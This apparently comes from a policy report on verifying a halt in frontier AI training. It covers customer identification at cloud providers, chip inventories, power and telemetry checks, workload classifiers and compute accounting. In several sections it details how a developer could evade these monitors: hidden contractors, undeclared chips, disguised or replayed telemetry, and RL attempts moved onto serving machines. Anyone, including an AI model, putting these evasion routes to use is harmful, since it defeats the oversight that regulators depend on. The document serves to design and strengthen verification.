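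| What to establish | Records | How the check can fail | How the failure may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Incorporation papers, tax number, government registries | A new shell company has perfectly good papers | It has no staff or product that would explain the order |
| Controlling owners | Ownership declarations, shareholder agreements | Someone holds the shares on the developer's behalf, or the developer has control by contract | The developer pays or guarantees the bill |
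| Subsidiaries and joint ventures | The developer's list of affiliates, compared with the provider's customer list | The developer leaves an affiliate off the list | The affiliate appears in the developer's accounts or tax filings |
| Resellers | Subletting terms, the customer's own list of customers | The customer claims to use all the capacity itself | It has far more chips than its own business needs |
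| End user | Contracts for the work, login records, data transfers | A contractor trains a model and hands over the weights | Large files go to the developer's storage, or its staff log in |

The end user is the hardest to identify. A contractor that trains a model to order can be a real company with real owners and a long history, and would pass all the other checks. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider will often be unable to verify what a customer says it is doing. The provider can at least require the customer to state in writing who it is working for, so that a contractor would have to lie to hide the developer and could not simply leave it unmentioned.

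A verifier can't ask for enhanced checks on every cloud customer, but it could concentrate on those that first rented chips, or sharply increased their orders, from about a month before the halt onward, since a developer that wants to hide its training needs somewhere to run it. Checking only these customers would miss a developer that set up its hidden capacity a year earlier, so the verifier should also look at older customers with no visible use for their chips.

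### When one provider rents from another

Providers also rent from each other, so a verifier can easily count the same chips twice or miss them entirely. Suppose one provider, Alder, owns 60,000 H100s and rents all of them to another, Birch. Birch owns another 40,000 and rents the combined 100,000 to the developer. The correct total is 100,000, but the verifier may get a different number depending on how it words its question to the providers.

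| What each company reports | Alder | Birch | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips that reach the developer, directly or indirectly | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | 60,000 counted twice |
| Only chips that it owns and rents directly to the developer | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 missed |
| All chips that it rents directly to the developer, whoever owns them | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Correct, but only Birch's word supports it |
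| Every chip by serial number, with its site, owner and user | 60,000 | 100,000, including Alder's 60,000 | 100,000 after matching | Correct, and both companies' records support Alder's 60,000 |

Double counting makes the developer look bigger than it is, which can hide chips it hasn't declared. Suppose the developer also rents 60,000 undeclared chips from a third company. Its true total is then 160,000, the same as the verifier's mistaken sum. If an outside estimate also comes to 160,000, it will seem to confirm that sum. The same error can distort the next stage of the work. When Alder and Birch each report that the same 60,000 chips are off, the verifier may credit the developer with switching off 120,000.

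Chips can be missed because a provider doesn't know who uses them, as well as through miscounting. If Alder rents chips to Birch, Alder may not know who Birch's customers are, so it can truthfully sign a statement that it does not supply the developer. The verifier should ask Alder to name its large tenants and say whether they rent the chips on. It should then ask Birch the same questions, and continue down the chain until it reaches a company that runs its own jobs.

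The number of chips Alder has installed should also equal the total it rents out, uses itself, keeps idle or has sent for repair. If Alder reports renting 60,000 chips to Birch and Birch accounts for only 45,000, the verifier has 15,000 left to find and knows whom to ask. The same check works for a chain of three or four companies, but each extra company adds another set of records and perhaps another country's confidentiality law.

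Serial numbers would settle most of these questions, but a cloud customer normally doesn't receive them, and a provider may move a customer's work between servers during the month. For shared data centers, the verifier may have to accept a count of chips by owner, site and type on a fixed date. This prevents the double counting in the example as long as Alder's and Birch's chips are in different buildings.

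### Chips the developer owns or leases itself

The providers' customer lists won't reveal chips that a developer buys or leases itself and installs in a rented building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives this as a main limitation of cloud billing records, along with each provider's records covering only that provider. The gap matters more now that Anthropic plans to lease computing equipment and rent buildings separately than it did when cloud companies supplied nearly everything.

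The records exist, but different companies hold them. The chip seller or equipment lessor knows how many chips it delivered and to what address. The landlord knows who the tenant is and what power is supplied. The developer's accounts should list the equipment as an asset or a lease, and its insurer probably has a list of what is in each building. Egan and Heim considered extending their scheme to hardware suppliers and to companies' in-house computing, but thought this would probably require a new presidential order.

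A landlord's electricity reading is a weak substitute for counting chips. By Epoch AI's figures for installed chips, 100 MW of computing equipment could be about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which together have the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s. The verifier has to know the type of chip, from the seller's records or by inspection, to estimate capacity well from the reading.

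An undeclared purchase is especially easy to miss at a site that is already on the list. For example, a developer might rent 80,000 H100s from a cloud provider at one campus and install another 20,000 that it bought itself. The landlord would confirm the site and the provider would confirm its 80,000 chips, so both entries would pass. At full load, the extra 20,000 H100s would draw about 29 MW on top of what the provider's chips use, but the verifier would notice only if it compared the meter reading with the number of confirmed chips. That is a good reason to make this comparison at every large site.

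The request for signed statements has to go to chip sellers, equipment lessors and the landlords of large data centers, as well as cloud companies. Landlords should be asked whether the developer, or anyone acting for it, occupies space or draws power in their data centers.

### The law on identifying customers

US law has come close to requiring some of this information, but almost always about foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to propose rules for US cloud providers. According to Heim and Egan, the rules would require providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, initially defined as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rules would also require foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers.

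The order also had a domestic reporting requirement that would have been more useful to a verifier. According to Ansari, it applied to providers with clusters that had fast internal networks and ran above 10^20 operations per second. That threshold is about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, so the reports would have listed the largest clusters but missed many smaller ones that could still be used to break the terms of a halt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

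Commerce's proposed rule, published in January 2024, would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report large training runs by those customers. Commerce had not issued a final rule when the order was revoked, and it appears not to have issued one since. The identification requirement also rested on an earlier order, from January 2021, so Commerce could in principle still finish that part, but a verifier can't rely on it for now.

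Congress then considered the narrower question of whether Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips by a "foreign person". The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, NDTV Profit reported. IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

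Without waiting for Congress, Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in ninety days, half of what the model terms allow. Commerce is therefore asking companies to investigate customers at roughly the scale that a verifier would need.

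The rule also deals with several of the evasions described above:

- It covers access through an intermediary, and Commerce expects suppliers to keep records of the data center's own KYC checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- It covers customers that train models for a restricted company, not just the company itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data center refuses to supply information about its customers, Commerce presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.
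- The threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading its work across connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

All three would be worth copying into the terms of a halt. The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Congress may settle the matter. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which includes limits on remote access by Chinese firms, to the annual defense bill. Congress had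 not yet passed that bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic are US companies, so identifying foreign customers would not reveal their accounts. A provider could comply with all of these remote-access measures, including the unfinished ones, without reporting that it rents 100,000 chips to OpenAI. The November rule now requires a license for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file reports (monthly, according to Katten), and those reports might show some of a US developer's capacity in these five countries. Elsewhere, the inventory depends on the developer's consent or on separate powers to compel records.

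### Testing the list against outside totals

An obvious test of the completed list is to compare its total with outsiders' estimates. The table shows how a missing cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would appear in four kinds of outside evidence about OpenAI. It uses Epoch AI's figures for 2025, except for the price of a chip-hour, which is its estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024.

| Evidence | Size of the missing cluster | Main difficulty |
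|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | About 110 MW out of 1.9 GW | OpenAI appears to round its figures to the nearest 100 MW |
| Cloud spending | About $1.7 billion a year out of $16.3 billion, at $1.95 per chip-hour | Prices differ between contracts and chips |
| Company filings | Possibly no separate entry | Filings mostly give dollars and future commitments, not running chips |
| Chip sales | Under 1 percent of the 13 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold | Sales records show who bought the chips, not who uses them |

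The power and spending figures are the most useful. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 based on power (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and 1.64 million based on spending (1.14 to 2.41 million). If the true number was 1.74 million, OpenAI could leave a cluster of 100,000 off its list and its declaration would match the spending estimate exactly. It could leave out nearly half a million and still be inside both intervals.

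We can roughly estimate the chance of catching the omission by treating the power method's error as a bell curve with the width that Epoch AI gives. Suppose the verifier sets its alarm so that an honest developer would trigger it one time in twenty. A developer hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would then trigger it about one time in ten, and one hiding 500,000 would still escape almost half the time. Combining the two methods doesn't reduce the error enough. Even if their errors were completely independent, which is optimistic, the combined interval would extend about 380,000 H100-equivalents to either side.

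Better modeling could narrow these intervals, but much of the uncertainty comes from the figures that companies publish. Rounding alone could hide 50 MW, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also sees a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overhead, which would mean the fleet is considerably smaller. It is also unsure whether the figures include the machines on which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, though it thinks they probably don't.

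The two kinds of evidence match much less closely for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was about 75 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations, including rapid growth late in the year and cheaper chips. A verifier who treated every such gap as a sign of hidden machines would spend much of the halt investigating differences in accounting.

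Outside evidence is more useful when it concerns a particular site. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon has a data center in Mississippi with computing power equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. At least one industry analyst claims that Amazon built it for Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks it likely, though not certain, that Anthropic is the only user. During a halt at Anthropic, the verifier could check whether the declaration lists this site and, if it doesn't, ask Amazon who uses it. Large data centers are hard to hide, and there aren't many of them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, only a minority of which held AI chips in 2023. The number has certainly grown since, but a verifier could still check the large sites one by one.

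The developer's payments are the other good check. An outsider has to guess the price of a chip-hour to estimate the number of chips from total spending, but an auditor with access to the accounts can match each payment to an entry on the list. At $1.95 an hour, 100,000 H100-equivalents cost about $420 million over ninety days. The 1,600 that could use up the training allowance cost about $7 million, which is small compared with OpenAI's total bill but too large to pass as office expenses. The auditor should also check prepayments, since the developer may have paid for the capacity long before the halt.

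A check of payments fails if the developer doesn't pay in money, or if somebody else pays. A provider might supply chips in return for shares or a license to the developer's models, and an investor might pay an affiliate's bill. The auditor therefore has to read the investment and licensing agreements as well as the invoices. If a provider can't match a large block of capacity to a customer's payments, the auditor also has to ask the provider who paid for it.

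## Confirming that the training clusters have stopped

Once the verifier has a list of the developer's machines, it can ask what happened to each training cluster when the halt began. The developer may have returned the machines, switched them off, disconnected them from one another, left them idle or used them for work that the terms permit. The table lists these options from the strongest evidence of a halt to the weakest. The reversal times are rough estimates and will differ between sites.

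| State of the cluster | What the provider can observe | Cost to the developer | Time to reverse | Sign of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned and rented to someone else | A new contract, account and payments | Loses the machines, perhaps for longer than the halt; may get some rent back | The new customer's notice period | The machines go back to the developer or an affiliate |
| Switched off | Each server's power state; almost nothing on the meter | Full rent, perhaps less electricity | Hours, or days for a very large cluster | A jump in power |
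| Links between servers removed | Dead ports on the network switches | Full rent, plus labor | Minutes if software disabled the ports, days if workers removed the cables | Ports come back and traffic resumes |
| Idle | Low power, inactive chips, little traffic | Full rent and some electricity | Minutes | Power and chip activity rise within seconds |
| Doing permitted work | High power and busy chips | Little or none | As long as it takes to start another job | Possibly only a change in the pattern of activity |

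A large cluster can do a lot of training between two inspections. At 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 35 hours to perform 10^25 operations, which is all that the model terms allow. A verifier that checked a supposedly idle cluster of that size once a week could miss the entire violation.

Switching a cluster off gives the strongest evidence that it has stopped training, but is also the most expensive option for the developer. Under contracts with minimum payments, such as Anthropic's, it saves almost none of the rent. For 100,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 per chip-hour, that rent is about $4.7 million a day. The developer will therefore want to keep its clusters busy with permitted work, which gives the verifier the weakest evidence. If the parties want stronger evidence, the terms should name the clusters that must be off.

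### Machines returned or switched off

Returned machines are good evidence that training has stopped only if the provider can't quickly take them back from the new customer. According to Heim and colleagues, providers rent some machines on demand, billing by the second or the hour, and reserve others for days or months. If the new customer rents a cluster by the hour, the developer could have it back the same afternoon. If the new customer is entitled to ninety days' notice, the developer can't get the cluster back during a ninety-day halt. The verifier should ask for the dates and notice period in the new contract, and for bills showing that the new customer pays.

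The new customer might be training for the developer, so it needs the same identity checks as any other large customer. If the provider keeps the machines for itself and holds the developer's weights, as Microsoft holds OpenAI's, the verifier should count the machines as returned only once the provider has agreed not to train on those weights. If nobody takes the machines, they are still idle, just no longer rented by the developer, and the provider should switch them off.

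Some developers may agree to return rented machines to their providers. A provider that can rent the machines to someone else at the same price loses nothing by crediting the developer for them. The developer's main worry will be whether it can get the machines back.

The provider can confirm that servers are off from two separate sources, the maintenance computer in each server, which works even on bare metal, and the power meter. However, a small restart may not stand out on a meter for a whole building. By Epoch AI's figures, 1,600 H100s draw about 2.3 MW, which could be mistaken for a change in the cooling load at a 100 MW site but would be obvious if the whole building were off. The developer should therefore switch off whole buildings, or at least whole rows with their own meters, instead of servers scattered around a working site.

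Someone could also move a switched-off server to another building and run it there. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. For a halt, the verifier could record serial numbers at the start, check a random selection during the halt, and put seals on the circuit breakers. These measures cost little compared with the rent for the computers.

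### Machines disconnected or idle

Without links to the others, each server can only train models on its own. A server with eight H100s could perform about 5 × 10^22 operations in ninety days, again at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed. That is far too little for a frontier training run but more than enough for fine-tuning, which the model terms also forbid. Removing the links is therefore evidence that pre-training and large RL runs have stopped, but not that all training has.

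The verifier also has to know which network links have been removed. Servers in a training cluster usually have a fast network for exchanging corrections and an ordinary one for storage and management. If only the fast network is removed, the servers can still exchange data slowly over the ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart warn that newer methods of distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. The ordinary network therefore needs a traffic limit, as it does on serving machines.

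If the provider runs the network, it can see whether each port on a switch is active and how much data passes through it. If the tenant designed the network, the verifier may have to send an inspector. A disabled port can be turned back on in minutes, but a crew needs several days to reconnect thousands of cables. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible technical solution in which chips encrypt the traffic between them. This could prove which chips are connected and even limit their number, but it depends on tamper protection that still needs research.

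Idle machines are weaker evidence because nothing physical prevents them from training. The provider can observe only that they were inactive when it took its readings. Power readings also leave some doubt because a chip's idle draw varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, in several idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts immediately after a heavy job. After adding a margin for meter error, they had to count any reading from 59.8 to 101 watts as idle.

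A developer could hide work within that range by keeping the chip's overhead at the bottom of it and using the other 41 watts for computation. Kimpson and colleagues adopted 0.51 trillionths of a joule per operation as their lowest energy figure for hidden work. At that rate, 41 watts is enough for about 81 trillion operations a second, roughly a quarter of the A100's 16-bit peak.

This is a worst case, because the low power draw came from multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. The verifier can also narrow the range of idle readings it accepts. The A100's high reading of 96 watts fell to 76.5 as the chip settled, so a chip that has supposedly been idle for a week should not still draw 96. Still, switching the server off avoids the problem entirely.

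### Compute accounting

Compute accounting turns these observations into a number that the verifier can compare with the limit in the terms. It uses one formula:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform. It is higher for shorter number formats, so an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chip achieves. Returning machines reduces the number of chips, switching them off reduces the time they run, and leaving them idle reduces utilization.

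Billing records give an upper limit on the computation that the developer could have done on the rented machines. The verifier calculates this limit by assuming that every chip ran at 100 percent utilization, in its fastest number format, for every hour that the developer held it. But the limit is often too high to be useful. For 100,000 H100s held for ninety days, it is about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, more than 150 times the 10^25 allowed in the model terms. To show that an idle cluster of this size stayed below 10^25, the verifier would need evidence that its average utilization was under 0.7 percent.

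#### A worked example

About 38,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in ninety days at 34 percent utilization. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations a second, and 34 percent of that is about 336 trillion. Over ninety days (7,776,000 seconds), each chip therefore performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 chips for the same total, period and utilization. They do not state the peak speed they used, but their answer implies about 630 trillion operations a second. With a peak of 989 trillion, 60,000 would be correct only if utilization were about 22 percent. They may have assumed a slower version of the chip or added a margin. A verifier who relied on their figure would conclude that a developer with 50,000 H100s could not have completed the run, when 38,000 would have been enough.

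| Assumptions | H100s needed for 10^26 operations in ninety days |
|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues: 34% utilization, peak speed not stated | 60,000 |
| 16-bit peak, 34% utilization | 38,000 |
| 8-bit peak, 40% utilization | 16,000 |
| 8-bit peak, 100% utilization (upper limit) | 6,500 |

The same run could therefore need from 6,500 to 60,000 chips, depending on assumptions that the verifier can't check from billing records. The verifier should use the last row to rule out a run and the third row to judge whether one was practical. It should also state the number format and utilization whenever it reports a total.

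#### Estimates from measurements

Measurements of what the chips did can bring the number down. Heim and colleagues list several:

- Counters inside each chip record how many instructions it executed.
- The rate at which the chip reads and writes its memory gives another estimate of the work done.
- Traffic between servers shows which ones were probably working on the same job.
- Power shows roughly how hard a server was working, although it does not rise in simple proportion to the number of operations.

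The counters would be the most precise, if the verifier could trust them. But Ansari notes that engineers designed them for debugging, and that software can access them through the chip's firmware. Leading chip firms would need an estimated eighteen months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter built into the chip, and it would then take another four years to become common. The verifier also has to know what a reading measures. The usual "GPU utilization" figure is the share of time the chip was running anything at all, so it can be high even when the chip is running at a small fraction of its peak speed.

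Power readings are harder to falsify if the verifier owns the meter, but they are a poor measure of how many operations the chips performed. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the values being multiplied. A developer can therefore run its declared work in a way that uses little energy and do hidden work with the energy saved, while the total still looks consistent with what it declared.

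They calculated the largest hidden computation that a power record could not rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The worst case was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. That figure assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work could still hide at least 0.41. With the tightest restrictions, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the fraction fell to 0.059. If H100s behaved the same way, that fraction of the capacity of 100,000 H100s over ninety days would be about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, still over the limit. Total energy can support a claim that a cluster was off, but it can't show how much a busy cluster computed.

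### Workload classification

When a cluster is busy with permitted work, the verifier needs to know what kind of work it is as well as how much. This is easy for permitted training on the small named cluster, but harder for a former training cluster that the developer says is now testing models, preparing data or running simulations. The verifier can try to check such claims through workload classification, which uses measurements and doesn't require reading the developer's code or data.

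Most discussions of how accurately workloads can be classified go back to the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains server-level measurements for more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on this data were 95 percent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, or designs. Telling designs apart is not quite the same problem as telling training from permitted work.

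Heim and colleagues give three reasons why the result may not carry over to frontier clusters. The researchers mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a real customer's. The studies also covered only a few hardware configurations and sizes. Finally, a 5 percent error rate may be too high when an error means reporting a customer to a regulator. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 permitted jobs and two prohibited ones, using a classifier with a 5 percent error rate on each kind. It will flag about 50 permitted jobs and probably both prohibited ones, so about 96 percent of its alarms will be false.

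A fourth reason is that nobody in those studies was trying to evade detection. In April 2026, Ansari rated classification as ready for use only with cooperative customers and noted that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Several researchers have since run such tests.

#### Tests against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. It caught at least 90 percent of the training in 15 of the 20 types of disguise that it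 had not seen before.

The worst result, 43 percent, came when the evader knew how the classifier worked and mixed serving with short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights. This gives the evader a modified model rather than a new frontier model, but the model terms forbid fine-tuning too.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, object that these readings come from software the operator controls. An operator could record the readings from a permitted job and replay them while running something else. On bare metal, the developer runs that software. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores getting around this by inferring how busy a chip is from delays in its computing and memory. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped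 a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, so their measurements did not pass through the operator's software.

A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings of the electric current, on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updates the weights. The four disguises tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For three of them, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of cases, even when it had not seen the disguise before. For the fourth, LoRA mixed with serving, it caught 48 to 88 percent, and a separate check for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

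A halted cluster allows a simpler test, because the verifier already knows what the machines should be doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or serving, then flagged anything that looked different. Although the detector had no examples of training to learn from, it found all 188 periods of training hidden among serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

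The weakness is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's machine. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, to the 340 stretches he used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The detector still recognized undisguised training, so a quick test would not have revealed the problem. To record an idle reference safely, the verifier should restart the servers with software it chooses and keep the developer's jobs off them.

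False alarms also add up across a cluster. One every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 16,000 chips would produce about 1,800 an hour. The verifier could ignore alarms unless they came from hundreds of chips at once, as they would in a large run, but it would then miss small fine-tuning jobs.

#### One meter for a whole site

Installing one power meter per building would be much easier than installing a sensor per chip. Large training runs alternate between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging corrections, which draws less. The cycle takes about a second, and because thousands of chips go through it together, it can be visible in the whole building's power supply.

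*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day.

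In small training experiments, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get equally good results. This is less of a deterrent during a halt, when a developer may have many idle chips. Even with 267 percent more computing required, 100,000 H100s could complete the equivalent of a 10^25 run in under six days.

These results come from simulated power readings in which the main training run accounted for most of the load. Kimpson and colleagues tested shares as low as 20 percent, but 1,600 H100s at a site with 100,000 would draw less than 2 percent, so the detector could miss a run that small. This is another reason to meter each row. A battery large enough to smooth out the site's power would hide the rhythm entirely, so the verifier should ask what energy storage the site has and place its meter between that storage and the chips. Other equipment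 with a similar cycle could also set off false alarms.

None of these studies tested classification on a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, the two current-sensor studies used one chip each, and the building-level study used no real building. The studies cover ordinary training and fine-tuning but not RL, which is harder to tell from serving. For now, classification is a reasonable way to decide which clusters to investigate, but it is too weak to clear a busy cluster that could train a frontier model.

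### The log to request

The verifier should ask every site for the same log so that it can later compare providers. The fields below cover what the verifier would need to know about a training cluster. Some providers will not have all of them, especially where the developer runs its own network or servers.

| Record | Fields | Time resolution | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Chip and server serial numbers, chip type, site, rack, customer account, start and end | Every change | Provider |
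| Server state | On, off, restarted, repaired, moved or replaced | Every change | Maintenance computers in the servers |
| Power | Reading for each row of racks and for the building | At least twice a second, each averaged over no more than half a second | The verifier's own meters |
| Chip activity | How busy the chip and its memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds, data in and out | Once a second | Provider; the developer on bare metal |
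| Network | Ports switched on or off; data sent between servers and out of the site | Every change for ports, every minute for data | Whoever runs the network |
| Jobs | Job number, servers used, start, end and declared type of work | Every job | The developer's scheduler |
| Faults | Missing readings, clock corrections, meter failures, software updates | Every event | Whoever keeps the record |

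The power resolution comes from the minimum that Kimpson and colleagues found for their building-level detector. Ordinary billing meters are too slow. Even a meter that averages over one second can erase a rhythm that repeats every second, because each reading contains one full cycle. A company that runs a data center should have little trouble storing the readings. One meter taking two readings a second produces about 16 million in ninety days, perhaps 250 megabytes. The nine chip readings for 100,000 chips would take about 28 terabytes over the same period, at four bytes each.

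As in the model terms, the log should begin at least thirty days before the halt. That month gives the verifier correctly labeled examples from the developer's actual clusters, which the MIT data can't provide. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be more feasible if the verifier also gets temporary access to the code, since it can then confirm the labels. If the halt is sudden, the verifier will have only the records the provider already keeps for the period before it. According to Heim and colleagues, providers keep such records only for as long as the law or their own business requires, so the first request should be to turn off automatic deletion.

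Providers should keep the log for at least a year after the halt. A model that the developer trained secretly might not appear until months later, and the verifier would then want to search the log for the training run.

The provider can make later changes to the log detectable by hashing each hour's records together with the previous hour's hash and sending the result to the verifier immediately. Altering an old record would change its hash and every later one, so they would no longer match the verifier's copies. The records themselves can stay with the provider, which protects the developer's secrets. A hash does not prove that a record was true when it was written, so the verifier should also compare sources that different parties control. For example, one source must be wrong if the chip readings show idle servers in a row that the verifier's meter shows at full power.

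The verifier can also inspect servers at random. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors can examine a random sample of chips and find out what each had been training. Current clusters do not keep such fingerprints, but sampling also works with current sensors. If 1,600 of 100,000 chips were training, in full servers of eight, a random sample of about 190 servers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that was training. The developer must not know in advance which servers the verifier will choose, or it will move the work elsewhere.

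Finally, the terms should specify how to treat missing parts of the log. The safest rule is to count the missing hours as training at full speed. One lost hour on a cluster of 16,000 H100s would then add about 1.1 × 10^23 operations to the developer's total, roughly 1 percent of the allowance in the model terms. An occasional fault would not put the developer over the allowance, but a four-day gap would use all of it.

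## Checking that clusters still serving users are not training

A developer that keeps serving customers during a halt also keeps most of the machines it would need for reinforcement learning (RL). Steady load and light internet traffic, which Heim and colleagues expected of a training run, are signs of pre-training and don't help to find RL. Generating RL attempts looks like ordinary serving, and tasks that involve browsing the web also create plenty of internet traffic.

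### How RL systems divide the work

An RL system typically has one group of machines that runs the current model to generate attempts, and another that calculates changes to the weights. The second group regularly sends new weights to the first. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on how to verify that machines are only serving, puts the usual interval between updates at a few minutes, but suggests that a few hours would probably work as well.

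Developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to RL or how they split that compute between the two groups, but a rough calculation shows that the split can be uneven. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses for that token (many current models use only a fraction of their weights at a time), and training on a token takes about six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But the essay cites research suggesting that a developer can make similar progress by training on only the most informative 5 percent of attempts, in which case generation accounts for 87 percent.

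A developer could use this split to break the model terms, which permit 10^25 operations of training on one named cluster. It could calculate the weight updates on that cluster and generate the attempts on its serving machines. If it trained on 5 percent of the attempts, the named cluster would stay within its limit while the whole run reached about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. The terms count the attempts toward the total, but the verifier would have to detect them on the serving machines.

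The developer would need spare capacity on the serving machines, a way to get the attempts out and a way to get new weights in. Each check below makes at least one of these harder.

### Matching tokens to machines

In token reconciliation, the verifier works out how much computing the developer needed to process its users' tokens and compares that with what the serving machines could do. The basic formula is:

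operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the computing needed for the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. If each model had 100 billion active parameters, that traffic would take about 4 × 10^23 operations a day, which 5,800 H100s could perform at 40 percent of peak speed.

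The formula omits some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The omitted work equals the work the formula counts once the text is about three times as long as the model's internal width, or around 24,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. A verifier that ignored this would overestimate the unexplained capacity of a developer whose customers send long documents.

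The verifier also has to count the tokens the model reads separately from those it writes. Chips can read a prompt in large blocks, but they write an answer one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. According to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which is developing verification technology, a rack of 72 GB200 chips running a model with 400 billion active parameters can read about 450,000 tokens a second or write about 100,000. By the formula, the chips run at 50 percent of their peak speed when reading and 11 percent when writing.

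#### A worked case

Suppose a developer has 100 such racks and reports 300 million requests a day, and that requests average 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens, the figures Cankaya takes from OpenRouter's data.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per day | 2 × 400 billion × 1.8 trillion tokens | 1.44 × 10^24 |
| Share of the racks' peak capacity | 1.44 × 10^24 ÷ 6.2 × 10^24 | 23% |
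| Racks needed to read the prompts | 1.62 trillion tokens at 450,000 a second | 41.7 |
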